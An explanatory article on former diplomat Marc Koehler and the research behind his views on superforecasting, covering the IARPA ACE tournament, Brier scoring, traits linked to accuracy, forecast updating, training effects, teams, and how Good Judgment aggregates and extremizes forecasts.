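# Marc Koehler on how superforecasters work

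## Marc Koehler and the forecasting tournament behind his views

Marc Koehler is a former American diplomat who became a top-ranked forecaster of world events and then an executive of Good Judgment Inc., which sells forecasts and forecasting training. He is a Superforecaster, a term that a research team first used for its most accurate volunteer forecasters and that the company now holds as a trademark. In public, Koehler has mostly talked about how Superforecasters reach a probability and when they change it. The research behind those views, which he did not run, comes from a four-year tournament funded by the US intelligence community. The researchers published their results, so his claims can be compared with data.

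### Career and public record

Koehler came to forecasting from government. According to the notes to NonProphets' *Ep. 69* (2019), a podcast interview, he served in the Foreign Service in China, Taiwan, South Korea, Nepal, Hong Kong and Sweden. In Washington, he worked at the State Department, the Pentagon, the National Security Council, the White House Situation Room and the Office of the Vice President.

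The podcast's hosts also say he ranked first on three prediction markets at the same time. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. One of the three was the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM), an internal market for US intelligence staff with access to classified information. The Good Judgment Project, the research team from which the company grew, ran another for its superforecasters. The third was Hypermind, an online market outside government.

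The hosts give no dates, scores or numbers of competitors, so the claim is hard to assess. First place on one market can be luck, since a trader who takes big risks will sometimes finish ahead of more careful ones. First place on three is better evidence, though not three times as good. If the markets carried similar questions and Koehler held the same opinions on each, one lucky streak would have improved his ranking on all of them.

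By January 2019 Koehler was vice president of Good Judgment Inc., in charge of government relations and joint head of analytics. He was senior vice president by the time of the company's *Future of Foresight webinar*, where he joined the psychologist Philip Tetlock, a co-founder of the company, and the foresight specialist J. Peter Scoblic to discuss Scoblic and Tetlock's *A Better Crystal Ball* (2021). The article, first published in *Foreign Affairs* in late 2020, proposes combining scenario planning with probability forecasts. A March 2026 copy of the company's staff page, preserved as Longterm Wiki's *Our Team*, lists him as a special advisor. He has therefore spoken about superforecasters both as one of them and as an officer of the company that sells their work.

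Koehler appears to have published no article on forecasting under his own name. Nearly all of his published words on the subject come from one interview, which Gossett wrote up as *How the Good Judgment Project's Superforecasters Use Data to Make Predictions* (2020) for the technology site Built In. In it, Koehler names the traits he associates with accuracy and comments on revising forecasts, pooling them and the limits of computer models. The podcast covered more topics. Its hosts list about ten minutes on how superforecasters think, followed by how the US government might best organize its predictive intelligence and how to formulate the right questions. They also list a segment on occasions "when the truth is not wanted", with a North Korean reactor project in Syria as the example, and others on Kim Jong-un, China and a possible new crisis in the Taiwan Strait. The notes include only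 the topics, not his answers.

### The ACE tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the US intelligence community's research agency, sponsored the tournament and ran it from 2011 to 2015 as a program called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). Tetlock recalled that some senior intelligence officials opposed the idea and younger staff pushed it through, in a talk that the Long Now Foundation summarized in *All it takes to improve forecasting is KEEP SCORE* (2015).

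Tetlock's earlier research was part of the reason for the tournament. In a study published in 2005, he had collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics, and found that the experts were overconfident and struggled to beat even simple statistical models. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) acknowledge a limitation of that study in *Forecasting Tournaments*. Tetlock had promised the experts anonymity to persuade wary professionals to take part, so their public reputations weren't at stake and they had little reason to do their best. IARPA wanted to know how good forecasts could get when people were trying.

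Five research programs competed, each recruiting its own forecasters and choosing how to question them and combine their answers. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project. Eva Chen, who worked for one of its rivals and later became Good Judgment's chief scientist, recalled in Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* that her first team had concentrated on algorithms for processing the crowd's answers. She said the Good Judgment Project had focused on the people, training them, tracking their accuracy and grouping them in teams before applying statistics.

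The Good Judgment Project recruited several thousand volunteers online. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a review for the research group AI Impacts, reports that before any selection, 83% were men, 74% were US citizens, their average age was forty, and more than half had postgraduate training. The project randomly assigned them to receive training or not, and to work alone, in teams or on a prediction market. This random assignment let the researchers estimate what each arrangement contributed.

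The intelligence community chose the questions. In the first two years there were more than 200, on matters such as the price of Brent crude oil, clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe. Over all four years there were about 500 questions and more than a million forecasts, according to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*. One question, which Kokotajlo quotes, asked whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. Like all the questions, it needed a deadline and an outcome that two people who disagree about everything else would have to agree on afterwards. Most questions were about events between a month and a year ahead. IARPA tried to avoid obvious questions by choosing ones for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%.

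This precision excludes much of what governments want to know. Steven Rieber, who managed ACE for IARPA, gave Popular Science the example of an official US assessment that "friction" would grow as China increased its military activity around Taiwan. Policymakers find the statement meaningful, but nobody can score it because it doesn't define friction or how much it would have to grow. Ordinary hedging has the same problem. Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean a probability of 10% or 90%, depending on the context, so a forecaster who uses it can't be shown to be wrong.

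### How to score a probability

IARPA graded the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared gaps between the probabilities given and what happened. If *p* is the probability given to an outcome, and *o* is 1 when that outcome occurs and 0 when it does not, then

Brier score = Σ (*p* − *o*)²

with the sum running over all the possible outcomes of the question. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 2. (Some papers count only one gap for a yes-or-no question, which halves every figure.)

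Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance of happening, and so a 25% chance of not happening. If it happens, she was off by 0.25 on both, and her score is 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125. If it doesn't, her score is 1.125. Someone who said 50% is off by 0.5 on both and scores 0.5 either way. Lower scores are better, so the more confident forecast does better by 0.375 if the event happens and worse by 0.625 if it doesn't.

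IARPA added up these scores over time as well as across questions, so a forecaster who moved to the right answer months early did better than one who reached it only in the last week.

Because the score squares errors, a forecaster gets her best average score by stating an event's true chance. If that chance is *p* and she states *q*, her average score over many such events is 2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2(*q* − *p*)². The first term reflects how uncertain the event is, which she can't change. The second is her own error, which is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so exaggerating and hedging both worsen her score. The table shows this for events with a true chance of 75%.

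| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.125 | 1.125 | 0.375 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.42 |

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 75% chance, about three in four of them happen. The forecaster in the table's last row is overconfident because she gives a 90% chance to events that happen 75% of the time. Tetlock and colleagues report that the project's forecasters showed very little overconfidence, about as little as weather forecasters, who are the usual model of good calibration.

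Good calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Someone who answers 50% to every question, in a set where half the events come true, is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which events will happen. Her Brier score is 0.5. A forecaster who says 80% and is right 80% of the time scores 0.32, which Kokotajlo places near the middle of the tournament's field. One who says 93% and is right 93% of the time scores about 0.13, close to the best individuals. All three are perfectly calibrated, but they differ in how well they separate events that will happen from those that will not, which researchers call discrimination.

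The table also shows why one outcome is not enough to judge a forecast. On any single question, the event happens three times in four, and when it does, the overconfident forecaster gets the better score, 0.02 against 0.125. Anyone who judged the two by one result would usually pick the wrong one. The better forecaster's advantage appears only in the average over many questions. With figures like these, it takes roughly 130 independent questions before her expected lead is twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Skill can therefore be judged from a tournament with hundreds of questions but not from a pundit's one famous call.

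The same caution applies to Koehler's own example, which is a single question. In the 2020 interview, he cited as a recent success a question from that April about how many people in California would have died of COVID-19 by the end of June. The superforecasters chose among five ranges, and before the end of April they had put 50% on the range from 3,900 to 19,000. The count on June 30 was 6,082. Gossett observed that the range was wide, that five options make for fairly good odds, and that no outcome can prove or disprove a forecast short of 100%. By the plain formula, a 50% forecast on the right range scores between about 0.31 and 0.5, depending on how the other half was spread. That is respectable for a confusing month, and the group's confidence rose afterwards.

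### The margins, and who the superforecasters were

The Good Judgment Project won ACE easily. IARPA had set accuracy targets that rose each year, and the project reached the final-year target by the end of the first year. After that, the agency dropped the other teams and kept funding this one.

According to Tetlock's own summary, which Kokotajlo quotes, the project beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. It also beat its university rivals, including teams from Michigan and MIT, by 30% to 70%. Tetlock has also said that it outperformed the ICPM. A margin of 60% appears to mean a Brier score 60% lower, such as 0.16 for the project against 0.40 for the control group. Tetlock and colleagues say that the project randomly assigned the people in the comparison group to work alone and without training, then took a simple average of their forecasts. That group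 is a fair baseline for measuring what the project's methods added, but a weaker opponent than a team of professional analysts would have been.

The percentages are best taken as approximate, because the published figures are not entirely consistent. Kokotajlo puts the project's combined forecasts close to a score of 0.13. If that was 78% better than the control group, the control group scored about 0.60, which is worse than the 0.53 he gives for random guessing. Perhaps the numbers refer to different sets of questions. Another measure, which avoids this problem, is how often forecasts were on the right side of 50%. The project's best method of combining forecasts achieved this in 86.2% of all its daily forecasts, while Kokotajlo gives 47% for chance and 75% for the average individual.

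Rieber told Popular Science that he hadn't expected superforecasters, "and I don't think anyone did." At the end of each year, the project put the most accurate 2% of its forecasters into separate teams, with forums where they could compare their reasoning. In the second year there were five of these teams, each with twelve members. Warren Hatch, who worked on Wall Street at the time and later became the company's chief executive, noticed only that some of his better teammates had disappeared. He began to copy their habits, explaining his forecasts in comments and revising them as news came in, and the project promoted him too.

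The researchers informally asked other experts what would happen to these elite teams. Some expected the "supers" to fall back toward the average, as people do when their early success was mostly luck, or to become conceited. Others expected them to keep doing well because they had been accurate before and were highly intelligent. The second group was right. In year two, the averaged forecasts of the superforecaster teams beat every rival program and the targets IARPA had set for year four.

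It is harder to say how much of this was individual skill. Tetlock and colleagues found no regression toward the mean from one year to the next. Kokotajlo, drawing on Tetlock's later book, reports some, with about 70% of superforecasters keeping their status. These findings can both be true because a group can maintain its average while some members drop out of the top rank. The 70% figure is far too high to be explained by luck alone, since only about 2% of them would then have returned to the top 2%. Across all the project's forecasters, accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with accuracy in the next.

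But the superforecasters worked under different conditions from everyone else in their second year. They had able teammates, and they had been told that they were exceptional, which may have made them work harder. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge this and list the experiments that would settle the question: telling ordinary forecasters that they are exceptional, or not telling the best ones, and measuring the effect on their scores.

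## What makes one person's forecasts accurate

When Gossett asked Koehler in 2020 to summarize what makes a superforecaster, Koehler named skill at recognizing patterns, a readiness to look for reasons why one is wrong, and the habit of checking the first answer that comes to mind. He also said that people who revise their forecasts in small steps are more accurate than people who make a forecast and leave it unchanged. The tournament allows a good test of these claims because the Good Judgment Project gave its volunteers psychological tests before each season and recorded every forecast they made.

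### Koehler's three traits

Pattern recognition comes up only in Gossett's paraphrase, which mentions a test called Raven's Progressive Matrices. Each item is a grid of shapes with one missing, and the test-taker picks the piece that completes the pattern. Psychologists use the test to measure reasoning ability because it requires no vocabulary or general knowledge.

Gossett also paraphrased Koehler on actively open-minded thinking, the psychologist Jonathan Baron's term for looking for reasons one's own view may be wrong. In a direct quote, Koehler asked whether people would then "completely reverse course and head in another direction if the information warranted".

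The third trait is what Koehler called cognitively reflective thinking, which means stopping to ask whether the first answer that comes to mind is right. The Cognitive Reflection Test measures this with questions that have a tempting wrong answer. One question from a longer version asks whether roses must be flowers if all flowers have petals and roses have petals. The two statements don't prove that they are, but it's tempting to say yes because roses are in fact flowers.

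Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, compared such test scores with accuracy for 743 people who forecast in both of the tournament's first two years. They measured accuracy with Brier scores on 199 questions, adjusted for how hard each question was. They left out the elite superforecaster teams, though including them did not change the results.

In the table, a positive correlation means people with higher scores were more accurate. The last column shows how often the higher scorer of two randomly chosen forecasters would also be the more accurate, assuming scores and accuracy both follow a bell curve.

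| Measure | Correlation with accuracy | Higher scorer is more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 | 53% of pairs |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 0.15 | 55% |
| Political knowledge (second-year test) | 0.20 | 56% |
| Raven's matrices | 0.23 | 57% |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 | 60% |
| Forecasts made per question | 0.49 | 66% |

Koehler is right that all three traits correlate with accuracy, but they do so only weakly. Raven's scores account for about 5% of the differences in accuracy, and open-mindedness for 1%. The correlations would probably be higher among the general public, because nearly all of these volunteers were good at puzzles, which makes it hard to tell them apart by their puzzle scores. They averaged 8.56 out of 12 on Raven's, against 7.07 for first-year students at the University of Toronto, and did about as well on cognitive reflection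 as students at MIT.

The correlation between Raven's scores and accuracy also shrank with time, from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50, perhaps because practice partly made up for ability. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, looked at all four years and found a significant correlation for Raven's only in the first two. Cognitive reflection, the habit of checking one's first answer, was significantly correlated with accuracy every year, making it the most consistent predictor of the three.

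Actively open-minded thinking was not a significant predictor in any of the four years. The questionnaire may be part of the reason. It had seven items rated from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.91, so most volunteers already described themselves as open-minded. A questionnaire also measures what people think about good reasoning, while Koehler was talking about what they do when the news changes. The number of forecasts per question is closer to a measure of that behavior, and it was the best predictor in the table.

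### Starting from a base rate

A forecaster needs a sensible starting number before she can revise it. The project taught its volunteers to start with the base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. Starting there, before looking at the details of the case, is called the outside view. Kokotajlo summarizes Tetlock's advice as anchoring on the outside view and then adjusting for those details. Koehler does not mention base rates in the interview.

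Suppose a forecaster is asked whether a new ceasefire between a government and a rebel group will last a year. She finds 40 comparable ceasefires, of which 10 lasted that long, so she starts at 25%. She then learns that the two sides' commanders have met in person. Commanders had also met in 6 of the 10 ceasefires that lasted (60%) and 9 of the 30 that failed (30%), so a meeting is twice as likely if a ceasefire is going to last. Of the 15 ceasefires with a meeting, 6 lasted, so she raises her forecast to 40%.

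The same calculation is quicker in odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the event will happen ÷ chance of the evidence if it won't)

Her starting odds are 10 to 30, or 1 to 3. Doubling them gives 2 to 3, which is 40%. A forecaster who ignored the base rate and started from even odds would have reached 67% on the same evidence.

Choosing the comparison group is harder than doing the arithmetic. If she counted only ceasefires with foreign monitors, she might find that 8 of 16 lasted and start at 50%. The method has no rule for picking the right group, and two careful people could disagree.

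Some evidence suggests that the advice works. In the fourth year, the project asked trained forecasters to tick which of ten taught principles they had used when they explained a forecast. Chang and colleagues found that using comparison classes was the only one significantly associated with better accuracy. Forecasts with that principle ticked had an average score of 0.17, against 0.37 for those with none ticked. Using other people's perspectives, the principle that sounds most like open-mindedness, was associated with worse scores. But forecasters chose which boxes to tick, and those who looked for past cases may have been better forecasters anyway.

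### Small steps and changes of direction

Koehler told Gossett that people who update "by little tiny steps" do better than people who "sort of fire and forget". This combines two habits, revising often and revising by small amounts, which Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) examined separately in *Small steps to accuracy*. They studied 515 people who worked alone and had changed their forecasts on at least ten questions, using 481 questions from all four years. To avoid circular results, they measured each person's habits on half of the questions and accuracy on the other half.

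The average forecaster made only two forecasts per question, the original and one revision, and moved by 20 percentage points. Splitting the group at the middle on both habits gives these Brier scores, where lower is better:

| | Infrequent updates | Frequent updates |
|---|---|---|
| Large updates | 0.432 | 0.374 |
| Small updates | 0.394 | 0.292 |

Koehler's comparison is roughly between the bottom right and top left of this table. The frequent, small updaters scored about a third lower, which is a large difference. The sample didn't include people who never revise, so this isn't quite a test of "fire and forget". Superforecasters also fit the pattern. After their promotion, they made 5.1 forecasts per question and moved by 11 points on average.

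People who often returned to a question and re-entered the same number were slightly less accurate than others, so revisiting a question was not enough by itself.

Updating in small steps and updating often seem to help for different reasons. Forecasters who updated in small steps tended to make accurate first forecasts, so they had less to correct. How often people updated was unrelated to the accuracy of their first forecasts but was the best predictor of the accuracy of their last ones. People who keep reading the news and revising get closer to the right answer over time.

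The forecasters Atanasov and colleagues studied revised their forecasts by nearly the right amount, if a little too cautiously. When the researchers recalculated each person's forecasts with smaller changes, the final forecasts became up to 4% worse. Enlarging the changes by 20 to 30% improved the scores by only 0.3%. So it would be a mistake to take Koehler's remark as advice to make every revision small.

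This also explains how Koehler can praise both tiny steps and a willingness to reverse course. The size of a revision should depend on the strength of the evidence. In the ceasefire example, a news report that is 1.2 times as likely if the peace will hold moves the forecast from 25% to 29%. Most news is like this, so most revisions should be small. Evidence 27 times as likely would justify going straight to 90%, and a forecaster who moved only to 30% because she preferred small steps would be wrong. Small revisions can also add up to a complete change of mind. Ten independent reports of the weaker kind, all favorable, would take her from 25% to 67%, and none would move her by more than five points. Kokotajlo reports that the project's guidance was to make many small updates and an occasional big one.

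A forecaster can change her forecast too much as well as too little, and there is a mathematical check for this. If her probabilities are sound and she starts at *p*, the squares of all her later changes should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*) by the time the answer is certain. For a starting forecast of 25%, that is 0.1875. Atanasov and colleagues found that people who made large updates exceeded this benchmark by 0.074 on average, and people who made small ones by 0.006. Excess movement can come from a bad starting forecast as well as from overreaction, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that people were a little too cautious. Someone who starts at 5% when the true chance is 25% will often have to change her forecast a lot.

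The advantage of small steps may depend on the kind of question. In about 73% of the tournament questions, a deadline mattered and the status quo held. On those, the probability of change should drift down as the deadline approaches, which favors regular small revisions. On the other questions, people who made smaller updates still tended to do better, but the link was weaker and not statistically significant in a sample of only 165 forecasters. Atanasov and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply where news comes in large pieces, as in sports or drug trials.

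### An hour of training

Koehler said that the habit of checking one's first answer is "part nature and part nurture". Mellers and colleagues took a similar view of the superforecasters as a whole, calling them "partly discovered and partly created" in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters* (2015). The data from the first two years support this. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, the intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness that people brought with them had a combined correlation with accuracy of 0.31, while the training and teamwork that the project assigned had one of 0.34.

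The project assigned training at random, so the evidence for nurture is stronger than a correlation. The training took at most an hour. According to Chang and colleagues, it covered base rates, how much to revise a forecast on new evidence, averaging separate estimates, using statistical models, and common biases in judgment. From the third year it also included advice on politics, such as finding out who holds power and what they want.

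Trained forecasters were more accurate than untrained ones in every year, by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%. In the first year, their average Brier score was 0.38, against 0.42 for the untrained group. Experience did not have the same effect. Untrained people who came back for the second year scored 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers.

The gain from training is modest, but Atanasov and colleagues estimate that an hour of training improved accuracy as much as an increase of about 1.5 standard deviations in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Trained forecasters also made 12% smaller updates to their forecasts, although the materials did not tell them to, and these smaller updates accounted for roughly 29% of the training's benefit.

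It is less clear which part of the training worked. In the first year, the project also tested a course on scenarios, which taught people to question their assumptions and imagine best and worst cases. This course did not include the lesson on base rates, yet it improved accuracy by 11%, about as much as the probability course. Perhaps any hour spent thinking seriously about how forecasts go wrong would help. The trained group also made more forecasts per question, so some of its advantage came from extra effort. The analysis counted only people who attempted more than 30 questions, which could distort the comparison if training affected who stayed.

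Good Judgment reports larger effects for the workshops it sells. In a handout advertising them, it says that participants were 8% less accurate than the crowd on its public forecasting site before the two-day workshop and 9% more accurate afterwards. The figures come from 1,563 forecasts made before the workshop and 6,989 made after it.

The handout reports no control group for this comparison. The forecasts covered 529 questions before the workshop and 724 after it. People who had just spent two days on forecasting might also try harder for a while, and those who found they were good at it may have kept forecasting while others stopped. Any of these could produce an improvement even if the workshop taught people little.

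For its longer course, which has four sessions and mentoring by superforecasters, the company does give a comparison. Over three months and 178 questions, graduates were 33% more accurate than untrained people who had joined the site at the same time and forecast on the same questions. This is better evidence, but the handout does not say that the company assigned people at random, and people who sign up for a long course are probably keener than those who only open an account. The true effect could still be larger than the 6% to 12% found in the project's trials, since this course is much longer than the training tested there. Only a randomized trial would show how much of the 33% is due to teaching.

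### Less bias or less noise

Koehler's three traits suggest that accurate forecasters do well because they catch their own mistakes, and the project's training was partly meant to correct biases. *Bias, Information, Noise*, a later analysis by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), suggests that this is not the main reason. The researchers included Tetlock and Mellers, who were revising their own earlier explanation.

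They divide a forecaster's performance into three parts. Bias is error in a consistent direction, noise is variation unrelated to the outcome, and information is variation that correlates with the outcome. In their example, someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. The Brier scores below are calculated from this example.

| Forecaster | Probability of two heads | Average Brier score |
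|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | 25% | 0.375 |
| Sees the first toss (information) | 0% or 50% | 0.25 |
| Thinks heads comes up 60% of the time (bias) | 36% | 0.40 |
| Relies on an unrelated toss by mistake (noise) | 0% or 50% | 0.50 |

The noisy forecaster gives the same two answers as the well-informed one, and both forecasters average 25%, which is correct. But her answers vary for no good reason, so she does worse than if she had ignored the toss and said 25% every time.

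To apply this to real events, the researchers imagine adding up all the evidence for and against an event into a single number, *Z\**, with the event happening if *Z\** is above zero. The forecaster has her own imperfect reading of that number, *Z*. Then:

- bias = average of *Z* − average of *Z\**
- information = covariance of *Z* and *Z\**, meaning how closely they move together
- noise = variance of *Z* − covariance of *Z* and *Z\**

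Separating bias from noise requires many forecasts by many people. Satopää and colleagues used yes-or-no questions that were open for at most 180 days, and focused on the forecasts people held 30 days before the answer was known. They found that training, teamwork and putting the best forecasters together improved forecasts mainly by reducing noise. According to Commoncog's summary of this research, *How the Superforecasters Do It*, less bias accounted for only about 25% of the improvement.

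An hour of training partly aimed at removing bias made people more consistent but, surprisingly, barely reduced their tendency to overestimate the chance of change. Among people working alone, the estimated bias was 0.46 without training and 0.45 with it, where positive values mean overestimation. Superforecasters had less bias, at −0.09, against 0.22 for trained members of ordinary teams. But the project had picked the superforecasters for their accuracy, so the comparison can't show what caused the difference.

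Much of Koehler's account is still true despite this. He said that certain traits and habits go with accuracy, and they do, whether they reduce bias or noise. Some of them seem to reduce noise. A forecaster who starts from a base rate depends less on whichever news story she read that morning, and one who questions her first answer is less likely to act on a passing impression.

The analysis also defines bias narrowly, as consistently overestimating or underestimating change. Satopää and colleagues could measure this because they arranged every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. A forecaster who clings to her first opinion and dismisses evidence against it will forecast too high on some questions and too low on others. Most people would call that a bias, and it is the one that actively open-minded thinking is supposed to prevent. But because the errors point in different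 directions, much of it would appear in this model as noise.

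## How separate judgments become one forecast

Good Judgment sells a group's forecast, so one superforecaster's habits matter to a client only through their effect on that forecast. Gossett described the company's process in 2020. A client in finance, energy or government brings a concern, and the company turns it into a question with a definite answer. About 40 superforecasters then enter probabilities and revise them. After several days, during which the company also tests the question's wording, an in-house algorithm combines the probabilities into one, which the company updates daily.

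### Writing the question

An early tournament question asked whether construction would begin on a canal through Nicaragua. Good Judgment's chief executive recalled on the podcast 3 Takeaways that the question didn't define construction. It could have meant a working canal, big roads through the jungle or a groundbreaking with a golden shovel, and in the end only the groundbreaking happened. If 40 people read a question in different ways, their probabilities will differ even if they agree about what is likely to happen in Nicaragua, and the average will mix answers to different questions.

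Dates matter just as much. An event with a 2% chance of happening each month has a 22% chance of happening within a year and a 70% chance within five. If the question has no deadline, two forecasters who agree on the monthly chance could give either number. Even "a month" can be ambiguous. In an August 2025 Good Judgment post, the superforecaster Ryan Adler used an on-air disagreement about Tesla shares to argue for exact wording. Answers need to be exact too. Friedman and colleagues found in *Value of precision* that translating numerical probabilities into vague words consistently made forecasts less accurate.

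A precise question can still miss what the client was worried about. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists "trivial pathways" as a common failure, where an event meets the terms of a question without mattering to anyone, as with the golden shovel. An event that does matter can also fall outside the terms. A government worried about Chinese pressure on Taiwan might ask whether there will be a naval blockade by December, and get a low and accurate probability while the pressure takes some other form.

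Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, call this a "rigor-relevance tradeoff". They interviewed 25 national security professionals about why US intelligence agencies had made so little use of crowd forecasts, and 56% gave answers the researchers classed as a lack of interest in probability estimates. The researchers found most interviewees through their own contacts, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

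One partial remedy is to ask several narrow questions about the same large issue. Campbell (2015) quotes the Good Judgment Project's description of its question "clusters", including one on European integration that included the Scottish independence referendum. Someone still has to judge what the answers together imply about the large issue, and the Brier score doesn't measure the quality of that judgment.

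### Working in teams

The project tested whether forecasters do better when they can talk to each other. In the first year, it randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, or to join online teams of up to 25 (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). The table gives average Brier scores for people with probability training, on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

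| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Year 1, alone but seeing others' forecasts | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Year 1, in a team | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Year 2, alone | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Year 2, in a team | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Year 2, superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Press coverage, such as Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds*, put the overall advantage of teams at about 10%. The table shows that the advantage grew over the life of a question. It was 5% to 13% in the first week and about a third in the last. Some of the benefit came from seeing other people's numbers, without discussion. The superforecasters' scores reflect selection as well as teamwork.

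Team members shared news articles, explained their reasoning and encouraged each other. Those who wrote more comments were more accurate, with a correlation of about 0.2 in both years. Members of the elite teams were more likely than others to share news and ask their teammates questions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, an analysis of team conversations, found that cooperative teams and teams that reasoned explicitly in probabilities did better. These are correlations, and good forecasters may comment more because they have more to say.

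Teams also risk groupthink, in which people keep their doubts to themselves to preserve agreement. The project taught teammates to criticize each other's forecasts constructively. Each member still entered a separate forecast, and the website did not systematically display teammates' numbers. The team's score was the median of its members' scores, so one person's bad guess hardly affected it. Teams beat individuals on average, so any harm from groupthink was smaller than the benefit of talking.

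Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) dispute the size of the gain in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*. When they controlled for other variables, the effects of teams and training on forecasting ability shrank, disappeared or sometimes reversed. They objected, as Mellers explains in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, that people chose which questions to answer and when, so some may have looked better than they were by picking easy questions and forecasting late.

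The 2014 study partly dealt with this. It compared people's scores within each question, and teams kept their advantage after the researchers adjusted for when people first forecast and how often they revised. Because assignment was random, any change that teams made in people's choices was also an effect of teamwork. The disagreement is largely about whether teams make people better at forecasting or lead them to forecast at better times. Only better forecasting helps a client who needs an answer in the first week, and the first-week gains in the table are small.

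### Do the errors cancel?

Koehler told Gossett that errors "tend to be randomly distributed" and fall "left and right of truth", so that one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. This makes sense if "truth" means the probability that the available evidence supports. It can't be right if "truth" means the outcome of a yes-or-no question, because if the event happens, the right answer was 100%, and no forecast can be higher than that.

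How much cancels then depends on whether people make the same mistakes. Suppose each forecast has a random error with a standard deviation of *σ*, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of *ρ*. The average of *n* forecasts has a typical error of

*σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

With individual errors of 20 percentage points, this gives:

| Number of people | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 |
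|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 12.2 |
| 40 | 3.2 | 11.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 11.0 |

If forecasters' errors are independent, averaging 40 forecasts reduces the error from 20 points to about 3. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging reduces it only to about 11, and adding another 960 people barely helps. The 0.3 is illustrative, but forecasters who read the same newspapers and think of the same historical parallels will share some errors. Teammates who exchange articles probably share more, so teamwork can improve each member's forecast while making averaging less helpful.

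Averaging also cannot remove a mistake that most people make, such as overestimating change, a bias that Satopää and colleagues measured. Superforecasters had little of that bias, so Koehler's description fits them better than it fits the public.

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on how much the number of forecasters matters. In the tournament's fourth year, the simple average of ten superforecaster teams, 139 people in all, had a Brier score of 0.166. With only two teams, or 24 to 28 people, the score was 0.176. A panel of 40 therefore probably gets most of the benefit of a larger one.

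Averaging helps even when the errors don't cancel. Suppose two people forecast 60% and 80%. If the event happens, their Brier scores average 0.20, while a forecast of 70% gets a better 0.18. If it doesn't happen, their scores average 1.00 and the 70% forecast scores 0.98. Because the Brier score penalizes large errors disproportionately, the average forecast always scores at least as well as the individual forecasts do on average, though it can score worse than the best of them.

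### Weighting and extremizing

A plain average gives every forecaster equal weight and counts last month's forecasts as much as this morning's. The project's algorithms gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. In the fourth year, Atanasov and colleagues used only the most recent 20% of forecasts on a question for ordinary teams, and the most recent 73% for superforecasters. In the superforecaster teams, the most accurate person had about 13 times the weight of the median one. If she says 80% and two people with the median weight say 50%, the weighted average is 76%, compared with a plain average of 60%.

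The algorithm then extremizes the result, meaning that it moves the combined probability away from 50%. For a combined probability *p*, the new value is

*p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*)

where *a* sets the strength of the adjustment. If *a* is 1, nothing changes. If *p* is 0.70 and *a* is 2, the result is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84.

When forecasters have different evidence, a group forecast of 84% can be justified even if their average is 70%. Suppose two people start from even odds and each finds a different piece of evidence that justifies 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone who had both pieces, and knew they were independent, would multiply the odds and get 49 to 9, which is about 84%. The average stays at 70% because each person has only half of the evidence. If both had read the same report, 70% would be correct, and extremizing (moving the average further from 50%) would make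 the forecast overconfident.

The right value of *a* therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, and the project estimated it from earlier seasons. It used 1.5 for ordinary teams, which would turn 70% into 78%, and 1.32 for superforecasters, which would turn 70% into 75%. The lower value for superforecasters may reflect how much information they had already shared. A stronger adjustment is also riskier. Moving from 70% to 84% improves the average score only if such events happen more than 77% of the time.

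Together, these adjustments helped less than choosing good forecasters did. They improved the ordinary teams' score from 0.228 to 0.203 and the superforecasters' from 0.166 to 0.156. So a plain average of the superforecasters' forecasts beat the full algorithm applied to about three times as many ordinary forecasters.

Koehler made a similar point in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, his only known publication on forecasting under his own name. He and Urtubey De Césaris, then the senior vice president and a director of Good Judgment, wrote that aggregation algorithms don't generally improve superforecasters' accuracy by a significant amount. The post was mainly about a different, better-known claim.

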